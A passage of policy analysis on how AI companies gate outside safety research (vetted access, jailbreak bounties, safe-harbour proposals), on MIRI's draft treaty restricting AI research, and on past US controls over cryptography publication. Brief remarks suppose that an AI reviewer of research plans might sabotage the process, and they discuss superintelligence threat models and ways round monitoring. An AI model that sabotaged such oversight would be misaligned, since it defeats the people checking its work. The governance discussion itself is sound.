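Researchers elsewhere can learn something from Stanford's reviews because the university has published the common risks and several case studies. Full example statements are available only to people at Stanford, since the applicants did not want them made public. Under the Chinese rules, annual reports go to the government and agencies share registration information with one another, but no one is required to publish the decisions.

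## Company permission for outside safety researchers

A university ethics committee can approve a study of Claude or ChatGPT, but the researchers still need the company's permission to use the model. A closed model runs on the company's computers, and outsiders reach it through accounts that the company can suspend. The company therefore decides who may study its product, and it has a stake in what they find.

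### How the owner controls the research

Every user accepts the company's terms of service, which list forbidden uses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", but allow evaluation and benchmarking within the rules. A researcher can measure how well a model solves chemistry problems, but she may lose her account if she checks, without OpenAI's agreement, whether it would help somebody make a poison.

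Until October 2022, OpenAI required developers to get advance approval for products built on its models. It then dropped this general requirement and monitored developers for violations instead. It still requires advance approval for some activities, such as national security work.

Even when a researcher is in good standing, the model may refuse a request or a separate filter may block it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that outsiders find it hard to tell which has happened. A study that finds no dangerous answers may therefore have measured the filter rather than the model.

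The law adds to the uncertainty, because lawyers have not settled how far two US laws apply to someone who gets a chatbot to misbehave by typing to it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or goes beyond what it authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted work. Some violations of either law are crimes.

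In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, argues that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A study of whether a chatbot gives racist answers, for example, may not count as security research. The policy also does not stop a company from suing.

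Researchers can avoid most of these problems by downloading a model with published weights and testing it on their own computers. But their findings may not hold for the closed models that millions of people use.

### Credits, vetted access and bounties

OpenAI and Anthropic both run researcher access programmes, but these mostly provide funding. Each normally gives a successful applicant up to $1,000 of credit for models that anyone can already pay to use. That is about an eighteenth of what Anthropic spent on computing for its experiment on supervising stronger models. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) states that participants get no exemption from the company's usage policy, even for red-teaming.

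OpenAI reviews applications every three months, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, and accepted applicants then wait four to six weeks for their credit. Someone who just missed a review could wait more than four months. Anthropic reviews applications monthly but doesn't notify the applicants it rejects or give them reasons. It sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. In both cases, a researcher with her own budget can buy access and start at once, so the wait mainly affects researchers without a budget.

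OpenAI is more generous to scientists who use its models as tools. In July 2026 it announced free access to ChatGPT's advanced features for 100,000 of them, starting with 10,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026).

Vetted access is closer to a licence, because it lets approved people do things that the filters block for everyone else. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also supply their registration details and confirm that they meet security standards.

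The second tier, Red Team Access, is for organisations that stage attacks on systems with the owner's permission. Anthropic lists the evidence it expects from company red teams, large and small testing firms, and government red teams. None of these categories fits a university group that wants to measure how dangerous Claude's hacking skills are. A university can apply, but it might struggle to show that it runs an established testing team.

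For the top tier, which covers attacks on systems such as power grids, Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. A researcher may therefore need approval from both the company and the government, as the partners in OpenAI's government-requested preview of GPT-5.6 did. An October version of the page lists reasons Anthropic might refuse an organisation, including the organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access. An honest laboratory could be refused on either ground because of the country it is in.

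Anthropic has had trouble keeping up with demand. In July, it aimed to answer every application within two business days, but by October its target was seven. By December, it was aiming for two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, and warned that Red Team Access was taking longer than that. Applicants who don't get a higher tier can use a lower one while they wait. A security writer at AppSec Santa (2026) got approval about three hours after Claude first blocked his work, but one case is weak evidence about the usual wait.

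OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes an equivalent scheme, which also checks identity and intended use. Reviewers consider, among other things, whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which is hard for a newcomer to prove. By April 2026 the company was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The contract for organisations lets OpenAI suspend access at its sole discretion. It also makes organisations cover third-party claims for damage caused by their misuse of the access, without the usual cap on liability. A small research group might not be able to accept that risk.

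For biology, the companies rely on bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a method that works across a wide range of harmful questions. Participants get free access to a copy of its latest model with the current safeguards. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar discovery in GPT-5.5.

| | OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty |
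|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers at universities and research organisations; nonprofits doing research | Individuals for the lowest tier; organisations for all three | Researchers looking for jailbreaks; Anthropic chooses whom to invite |
| Vetting | Relevance of the proposal; legitimacy of applicant and institution | Identity, type of work, security standards; proof of testing work for the second tier | Application form |
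| Time to decision | Quarterly review, then four to six weeks for the credit | Two days, two weeks or no target, depending on the tier | Rolling review, no stated target |
| Appeal | For suspended accounts, through the help centre | None stated; can reapply after seven days | None stated |
| Publication | No prior approval | No prior approval in the program guide | Forbidden without Anthropic's consent |

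Filters can still block approved users. In a September email reproduced by Fintable (2026), Anthropic directs them to a form for reporting blocks they believe are mistakes. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### Who may publish

The rules on publication vary far more than the application forms. Under its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes papers about its models and asks researchers to report safety problems immediately, but does not require them to submit a draft. The Cyber Verification Program allows independent bug hunting and coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the software's owner agree on when to publish. But the program normally requires Anthropic to retain users' data to watch for misuse, so the company could see the results of a critical study before the researchers publish them.

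The bounties are much stricter. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may reveal that the program exists and that they took part, but they need Anthropic's permission to publish a jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. Anthropic may publish the data they submit without asking them. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

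Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak still works, particularly if it reveals information about biological weapons. It might make sense for a while after a repair, because a similar method could work on another company's model. But an indefinite ban also prevents other scientists from learning how often safeguards fail or checking whether a repair worked. A researcher could report those findings without giving the method, but the agreement would still require her to get permission.

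Someone who wants to study jailbreaks and publish the results has few good options at Anthropic. The company can exempt close collaborators of its employees from the usage policy. Everyone else can join its bounty and give up control of publication, or work under the ordinary rules and risk suspension. OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026, but it excluded jailbreaks except in occasional private campaigns (OpenAI, 2026).

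Grants can be a way around this. The AI company Thinking Machines asks for a one-page summary and promises to review proposals within a week of the deadline, according to its *Safety Research Grants*. Successful teams get up to six months of model access and support. Anthropic also pays fellows to do safety research for four months. More than 80% of its earlier fellows produced papers, but fellows mainly use public or open models, and Anthropic sets the research priorities.

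### Evidence of lost research

Most of the evidence comes from Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 researchers who wanted companies to change their rules. They compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason when they enforced their usage policies, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a visible appeals process.

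The group knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but kept most of the details private to protect the researchers. They did describe one case, in which an artist's tests suggested that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation, and he lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees. Reid Southen, one of the two people who reported the case, was also an author of the 2024 paper.

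The authors and their colleagues described other effects from their own experience. Some researchers picked safer topics because they feared losing accounts they needed for all their work. Others shared their findings only with close contacts. Several believed that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes.

These were informal conversations rather than a survey, and Longpre and colleagues don't say how many people or projects were affected. They acknowledge that their sample left out researchers who had been too worried to start, which probably makes the problem look smaller than it is. Their interest in reform may have made it look larger. They also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, and they list many published studies that bypassed safeguards, so the rules did not stop the field. Klyman and colleagues reply that laboratories with direct connections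 to the companies do much of this work.

Little had improved a year later, when Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. There is no comparable audit of the 2026 rules, but OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing suggests that outside researchers still need permission.

### A safe harbour

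Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research. Under the legal part, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their work as authorised under the computer-misuse law and make no claim under the DMCA. Under the technical part, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake.

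The protection would cover tests of any behaviour, including behaviour the usage policy forbids. In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy and avoid damaging the service. They would also keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. After that, the company could not block publication of the finding unless publishing it would break the law.

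Like an exemption, a safe harbour would require no application. If a dispute arose, someone would review what the researcher had done. The company could not be the sole judge of whether she had acted in good faith, whereas Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. Malicious use and research that ignored the rules would still be punishable. A company's promise could not protect anyone from prosecution, which matters for tests whose output may be illegal, such as some images.

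Protecting researchers' accounts is harder, because researchers and attackers ask the same questions and a company's software has to distinguish between them. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities, nonprofits or the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power, could certify researchers in advance. Each institution would get its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. Companies that didn't want to share control could instead offer an open appeals process, preferably with independent reviewers.

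More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter supporting a safe harbour in March 2024. That June, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, asked Congress to write one into law. The memo recommended extending the safe harbour for social media research in a proposed bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, to cover generative AI. It also recommended that the Defense Department's AI bug bounty pay for reports of unsafe behaviour as well as security flaws. Several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government required them to.

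Klyman and colleagues went too far in claiming that safety testing creates no additional risk. They are right that hostile governments will look for flaws anyway, but a published jailbreak can help people who could not have found it themselves. This is why the 90-day delay is an important part of the proposal.

### What companies and regulators adopted

In response to a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour for security research to "academic model safety research", although the authors thought the wording was still ambiguous. OpenAI later banned unsolicited safety testing, which makes it harder for researchers to know how much the safe harbour protects them.

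In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI testing that any company can adopt. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if someone else sues them. CyberScoop contrasted this with the tighter control that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept over outside testing. OpenAI, for instance, chooses the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

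Researchers asked for a copyright exemption that would let them get around technical protections to study bias and safety in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported the request, but the Librarian of Congress, who rules on such requests every three years, rejected it in October 2024. The Register of Copyrights had advised that an exemption would not solve the researchers' difficulties, because they came from the companies' control of their platforms rather than from the DMCA. Klyman and colleagues had also warned that an exemption would not be enough, since it would leave the computer-misuse law in place.

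### Whether a neutral body should decide

The companies have a good argument for vetting. A request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from a hospital's security team or from a gang that wants to extort the hospital. Identity and a record of honest work are among the few things that distinguish the two. If people could unlock a model just by claiming to be researchers, criminals would make the claim too. OpenAI admits that its checks won't prevent all misuse, but expects them to reduce it when combined with other safeguards.

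The security practitioner Graham Helton compares the system to banks' checks on risky customers. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, he finds it unclear whether Anthropic is worried about safety or its own legal liability. Both concerns are plausible and would justify checking a customer's identity, but not favouring friendly researchers over critical ones.

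A company's conflict of interest is greatest when it judges research on its own product. The benefit of finding a flaw (*B* in the earlier inequality) goes mostly to the public, while the company suffers the bad publicity. It may therefore refuse studies that a disinterested reviewer would approve. This worry hardly applies when a hospital wants to test its own network with Claude, so there is less need for an outsider to decide such cases.

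A neutral body could stop a company from choosing only friendly researchers. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for a clearinghouse that would accredit AI evaluators, help fund them and assign auditors to audits. But Longpre and colleagues recognised that companies could still exclude their critics if they chose which institutions certify researchers. Institutions held responsible for misuse might also become too cautious. A government body would have its own interests, as the secret review of new models showed.

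Even if a neutral body certified a research group for a year or more at a time, the company would still run the model. The company could provide a weaker version or leave the filters on, and a certified researcher might have no way to tell. The neutral body would need the power to settle complaints about access and to limit how long a company could delay publication. Without a limit on delays, the public might never read the results, even if the body certified the company's harshest critics.

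A smaller reform would leave ordinary applications with the companies and send only disputes to the neutral body. Anthropic could continue to approve most Defense Access applicants within two days, but a researcher who lost her account after reporting an embarrassing flaw could appeal to that body.

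## A draft treaty that would restrict AI research

Most of the rules described so far control models, tests or access. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published a draft treaty that would also outlaw certain kinds of AI research, no matter how few computers the work needed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text with a commentary on each article.

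The draft defines artificial superintelligence as any AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The drafters expect that building one with anything like present methods would destroy humanity. They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, and they think this could take decades.

The United States and China would lead the treaty through an Executive Council on which each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would approve training runs, track chips and decide which research to restrict. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues, however, that political will often looks absent until a crisis or a near miss creates it.

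### Why a limit on computing would not be enough

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), relied on a worldwide cap on computing power. Scher and colleagues argue that a cap alone would fail because training methods keep improving. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 10²² in a little over four years. To hold ability constant, officials would have to lower the cap just as fast, and would eventually be policing home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would work and think it would be wrong to try.

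Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors would have plenty of warning if computing needs fell steadily, but they might not see a jump that large coming. The drafters' third worry is that somebody will find a different way to build AI that needs little computing power.

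They describe restricting research as "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make a halt last.

### The limits on training

The draft sets its thresholds in FLOP. The examples in the table use the earlier rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter for each token.

| Training run | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens |
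| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, written approval and monitoring | 10 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | 100 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | 100 billion parameters, 200 billion extra tokens |

The ban's size threshold would be one hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that threshold, including China's DeepSeek-V3. Under the treaty, people could keep using those models but could not retrain them heavily.

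The draft enforces these limits mainly by regulating chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to be kept at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A laboratory with a larger cluster might have to move it, but could still own the chips and use them remotely.

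The number 16 makes sense given the training thresholds. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity. Sixteen chips would then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and reach 10²² FLOP in about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. Reaching 10²⁴ would take about five years. Scher and colleagues assume 50% use and less precise arithmetic, which runs faster, so their estimates are 7.3 days and two years. Under either set of assumptions, a small group could cross the lower threshold without inspectors noticing but would struggle to reach the upper one.

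A university that wanted to train the 10-billion-parameter model in the table would first have to hand over its training code, give the technical body supervised access to its data and estimate the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and pause the run if it found something worrying.

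The draft sets no deadline for the inspectors, so the university has to wait if they are slow. It also gives the university no way to appeal. Only governments can use its dispute procedure, which requires them to answer one another's concerns within five days.

Approved runs may use only techniques on a whitelist kept by the technical body. Nobody could try a newly invented training method at this scale until the body added it to the list. The middle band therefore lets people make new models with known methods but leaves little room for studying the methods themselves.

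### What Article VIII forbids

The restrictions on research are in Article VIII, which lists four kinds of work:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its ability towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation needed;
- ways to train a model on scattered computers outside monitored sites, or to evade the training thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
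- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The last three mainly protect the monitoring. For example, a data centre full of more efficient chips would be easier to hide because it would use less electricity.

The first category depends on the words "significantly" and "dramatically", which the draft does not define. A method that saved 5% of the computation would probably not count as dramatic. But about 21 such savings, compounded, would cut the computation to a third, which is the yearly progress the drafters want to stop. A reviewer who judged each method separately might approve them all.

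The draft exempts research on specific applications if it does not advance general abilities. It encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, and nobody would have to apply for permission to do it. The limits on training would still cover a large medical model, unless the technical body made an exception.

Restricted research would be either controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and make it available to the technical body for review. Prohibited research would be illegal. The draft leaves it to a Research Controls division within the technical body to sort the four categories between the two groups.

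The ban also covers people who assist prohibited research. Member states could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or supply tools for it. A professor could therefore break the law by explaining a forbidden experiment in a lecture, even if they had never run one. Methods already in textbooks would presumably stay legal, because the four categories cover improvements. The same list of banned assistance appears in *Article VIII* of the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

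Every member state would have a representative in the Research Controls division. The division would answer researchers' questions about whether a project was allowed, and could revise the limits on research when the field changed or a researcher asked. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

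This is much faster than the American rulemaking process that Mark and Scher thought too slow for AI, so the rules would lag less behind the field. The speed would also create uncertainty for researchers, because a project could become illegal within a day and the draft has no rule for half-finished studies. Loosening the rules would be harder than tightening them, because either the United States or China could veto any loosening.

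Researchers could also make restricted discoveries by accident, so each country would need a secure system for reporting and containing them. Someone who stumbled on a much cheaper way to train models, for example, would be expected to tell only the authorities.

### Safety research and three sample projects

Article VIII does not explicitly exempt safety research. It restricts only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine the monitoring, so safety work that does neither is allowed. A separate article lets the technical body make exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. These exceptions are closer to waivers than exemptions, and either leading country can veto them.

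The gap matters because ending the halt is supposed to depend on safety research. The drafters suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers would have to do this without making the systems much more capable.

Three projects show how the rules might apply.

Article VIII would not stop a hospital from training a program to find tumours in X-rays, since the program has one medical use and no general abilities. If the training run stayed below 10²² FLOP, the hospital would not have to report it.

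The treaty would probably allow a university team to test whether an existing chatbot lies to its users, because the team would only send the model questions and would not train it. But according to the commentary, the ban would need to cover better algorithms for running a model as well as for training it. If the team found a technique that made an old model far more capable, that technique might be restricted.

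The third project is Anthropic's experiment in which Claude agents worked on supervising stronger models. It would probably count as restricted because it was capabilities research as well as safety research. The Research Controls division would have to decide whether to monitor or ban it. Article VIII applies at any scale, so a small training run would not exempt the project.

The drafters would probably accept that result. They think handing alignment research to AI systems might work but would be an irresponsible gamble, partly because early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may not be safe to use. An opponent could reply that banning such experiments would prevent anyone from finding out. In a 2025 talk for the research organisation FAR.AI (*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*), Aaron Scher, the draft's first-named author, acknowledged how hard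 it is to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

### Registering plans and submitting papers

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways for governments to check that nobody is doing forbidden research. They include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, inspectors stationed inside companies and software that monitors employees' computers. Two of the 28 would add approval gates to ordinary scientific work.

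Under the first, organisations and researchers whose work comes close to the boundary would register their plans before starting, and an authority would look for projects likely to break the rules. Scher expects this mostly to prevent accidental violations. It would also take away an excuse, because anyone who then did forbidden work must either have avoided registering or have received a wrong answer from the authority.

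Under the second, the same people would submit their results before publishing them, and the authority would check them for forbidden research. Scher's precedents include the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons design secret by default. Computer scientists often share code in public as they write it, and he accepts that those in high-risk fields would have to stop.

A team at a former frontier laboratory that wanted to study how a model stores facts would have to register its plan and wait before running the experiment, then wait again after writing the paper. The second wait would delay everyone else who hoped to use the result, but not the team's own next experiment.

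Scher hopes automation would keep both waits short. He notes that ethics boards and regulators of drug trials also review research in advance, but much more slowly than software could. A team running 14-day experiments would complete about 24 a year if each plan took a day to clear, compared with 8 if each took 30 days.

Nobody has yet shown that software can do this job well. The reviewing system would have to recognise a dangerous idea from a short plan, which Scher admits is difficult because the later effects of research are hard to predict. Discussing a similar proposal for checking code, he adds that people might trick the AI reviewer, or that the reviewer might sabotage the process.

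Some cases would still need human reviewers. If 20,000 researchers each registered ten plans a year and the software wrongly flagged 2% of them, officials would have to clear 4,000 harmless projects a year, or about 16 every working day. Even if the average wait were short, unusual projects could be delayed for a long time, and researchers often learn the most from those projects.

### Experiments too small to find

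The chip rules would miss much of the research that Article VIII forbids. Scher cites a 2025 study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers came up with about half of these innovations using less computing power than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s is half the chip limit, and 10²¹ FLOP is a tenth of the lowest training threshold. At the 40% rate used above, eight chips would complete that much computation in under four days.

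Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, so inspectors would have to watch people instead. He thinks this is feasible because perhaps tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, though estimates range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. Under the draft treaty, governments could monitor where former AI researchers work, and American and Chinese officials could interview them.

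Many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large model, so a secret group would also eventually need more chips to test its ideas at scale. If it tried to use a monitored data centre, inspectors could see that its training code contained an unfamiliar method.

Most people would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that the threat of punishment, stigma and the loss of investment would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

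A rough calculation shows how much the treaty relies on that guess. If progress in training methods slowed in proportion to effort, cutting effort to 10% of its former level would stretch the time needed for a hundredfold saving in computation from about four years to about 42. The real slowdown might be smaller, because the people who carried on could be unusually able or determined, and they might have AI systems to do the work. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any treaty takes effect, and AI systems are much easier to copy and hide than human researchers.

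The estimate covers only the research that the treaty is meant to stop. Scher does not estimate how much permitted research would also disappear. A student choosing a subject might avoid machine learning altogether if working in one branch of it could lead to prison and officials could change overnight which research was banned.

### What the halt would cost

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would give up useful AI abilities, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would lose money, and inspections might leak secrets. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also count the slower arrival of AI's benefits among the drawbacks of a halt, and say that a halt is "not a complete strategy".

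The drafters reply that existing models and specialised programs would remain available, and that the other benefits of AI don't justify even a 10% chance of human extinction. By the earlier inequality, a 10% risk is worth taking only if the benefit is more than a ninth as large as the harm, and few people would value anything at a ninth of human survival. A halt would also postpone most of the benefits rather than cancel them, although they would come too late for people who died in the meantime of diseases that better AI might have cured.

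The calculation works less well for a single research project. The 10% is a guess about the whole race to superintelligence, and one paper on training methods adds very little to that risk. The treaty would restrict the paper anyway, because thousands of small contributions together create the danger. The same reasoning would justify restricting almost any general advance in AI, so the treaty's effect on research depends heavily on how narrowly the Research Controls division defines what is restricted.

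### Who would hold the power

The division's decisions could do harm even if everyone involved meant well. Scher warns that badly designed restrictions could damage permitted research. Scher also warns that officials acting in bad faith could use the checks for political repression or excessive surveillance, or to suppress legitimate science. Scher and colleagues hope that the harm outside AI would be negligible, but admit that the restrictions might have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

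They suggest three safeguards: shared control between countries, narrow legal powers and openness about how officials use them. The draft text provides little of this openness. The technical body would keep the details of its model tests secret unless its head thought that publishing them might reduce the risk of extinction. The division would not have to publish its reasons for prohibiting a line of research. Some of this secrecy would be justified, as with jailbreaks.

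The draft treaty would let a researcher's own government sit in when foreign officials interview her. This is meant to protect her from misconduct, but she would be unlikely to mention a secret project run by that government with its representatives in the room. The draft partly makes up for this with confidential reporting channels and a duty on member states to offer whistleblowers asylum.

The drafters also argue that having no treaty would be worse, because they expect a private company would then build superintelligence, leaving between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. People who share that expectation may reasonably prefer an intrusive treaty, but to those who don't, the treaty would give two governments new powers over scientists to prevent something they don't expect to happen anyway.

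### Guessing where research will lead

Article VIII would have reviewers judge research by what it might make possible, and the transformer shows how hard that is. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 in a paper on machine translation. A reviewer at the time could reasonably have classed the project as a specific application and cleared it, but it became the basis of the general-purpose models that the drafters now fear.

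The draft has some protection against such mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly approved research, the whitelist would still keep the new method out of large training runs, and the division could restrict later work. But neither safeguard would undo what people had already learned from reading the paper, so cautious reviewers might prohibit anything doubtful, including safety methods whose value nobody had yet recognised.

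### People who reject the premise

Other critics think the danger is too small or too distant to justify the treaty's restrictions. AI researchers are divided on the risk. The drafters cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most of the others presumably gave a lower figure.

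The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the safe-harbour proposal for outside researchers, reject the idea that superintelligence is imminent in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, with people still in control. They would rather make society better at withstanding accidents and misuse than limit who can have the technology, because they think limits would concentrate power and leave the world more fragile.

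Scher and colleagues answer that defence will not always keep up with attack. A biological weapon may be far cheaper to make than to protect against, and even where defenders can win in the end, attackers may get better tools first. This is a good argument for restricting some kinds of research, particularly in biology. It is a weaker argument for a general ban on more efficient training methods. Such a ban makes sense only if superintelligence is possible and close enough for the next few years of research to matter.

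The drafters argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so governments should stop well short of the point where one might. Given the same uncertainty, Narayanan and Kapoor instead favour policies that would be useful even if the forecasts turned out to be wrong.

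## Cryptography and the right to publish without permission

The draft treaty would make it illegal to publish some AI research. The US government has already tried to control publication in another part of computer science, cryptography, the study of secret codes. In the 1970s and 1980s officials relied mainly on patent orders, grant conditions and requests. They also required export licences for encryption software, until a graduate student's lawsuit put those licences in doubt. Lawyers now use the rulings in his case to predict what US courts would do about AI.

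### The agency and the professors

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). For most of the agency's history, few outsiders published anything about codes, until banks and businesses began sending valuable data between computers and university researchers looked for ways to protect it.

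According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), the NSA worried that foreign governments might learn from published papers how to make codes it couldn't break, or find out that their existing codes were weak. Papers might also expose weaknesses in American codes. Some American equipment still in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, so a new idea could compromise it.

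*Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that in 1975 the NSA tried to stop the National Science Foundation (NSF) from funding any cryptography research, claiming that only the NSA had the authority to fund it. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for the claim. But two years later, the NSF agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. The NSF kept the final decision and said it would not accept unexplained objections.

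Also in 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned a professional engineering society that the cryptography talks at its planned symposium at Cornell University might break the law on arms exports. The NSA said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee agreed. The symposium went ahead and the government took no action, but professors presented some of their students' papers. Stanford's lawyers had told one student that the university might not pay to defend him as it would a professor.

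The threatened work included RSA, an encryption method named after its inventors, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. Anyone can encrypt a message with a number the recipient has published, but decrypting it requires the two large primes whose product is that number. RSA later became one of the main ways to protect internet traffic.

Patent law gave officials a stronger power. Under a 1951 act, the Patent Office must order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency asks. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, received such an order in 1978 for an encryption device. He faced two years in prison if he described the device to anyone except federal agents, and the order gave no reasons, end date or means of appeal. The government rescinded the order about two months later, after protests and press coverage. According to a report by the U.S.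 Congress, between 4,100 and 5,100 secrecy orders, for inventions of every kind, were in force at any time during the two decades after 1958.

In January 1987 the Army used this power against Shamir and two colleagues in Israel, who had found a way for someone to prove her identity without revealing her secret code. They had already lectured on it in three parts of the world, but the order required them to warn every American who had heard about the work not to disclose it. Landau reports in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that the government withdrew the order within two days after computer scientists and a journalist called the NSA. Shamir believed that the NSA, which understood the field better than the Army did, had persuaded the Army to back down.

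### A grant clause and a voluntary review

In the summer of 1980 the NSA told the NSF that two grant proposals, from Adleman and Rivest, would probably produce results too dangerous to publish. It suggested that both men ask the NSA for money instead. The NSF approved Adleman's grant that December, on the condition that he report any result that might need to be classified and delay publishing it for up to 60 days while officials decided whether to classify it. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to the wording, and his grant came through in September 1981. Landau writes that Adleman was refused funding, but the NSF's account shows that he got it after a delay.

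The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, also asked for talks with universities and warned that he might otherwise seek a new law. A nine-member study group, which included the NSA's general counsel, considered making researchers submit every cryptography paper to the agency. It rejected the idea, partly because its members had no security clearance and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

The group recommended voluntary review instead. An author would send a paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal, and the agency would suggest changes and explain them where possible. If the author and the agency disagreed, the author could ask a committee of five for advice but was free to ignore it. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought that voluntary review could become compulsory and that weak encryption in private business endangered the country more than published research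 did.

| Design choice | NSF grant clause (1980) | Voluntary review | Export licence for encryption code (1996 to 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A result that may need classifying | The author chooses to submit | Making code available to foreigners, including online |
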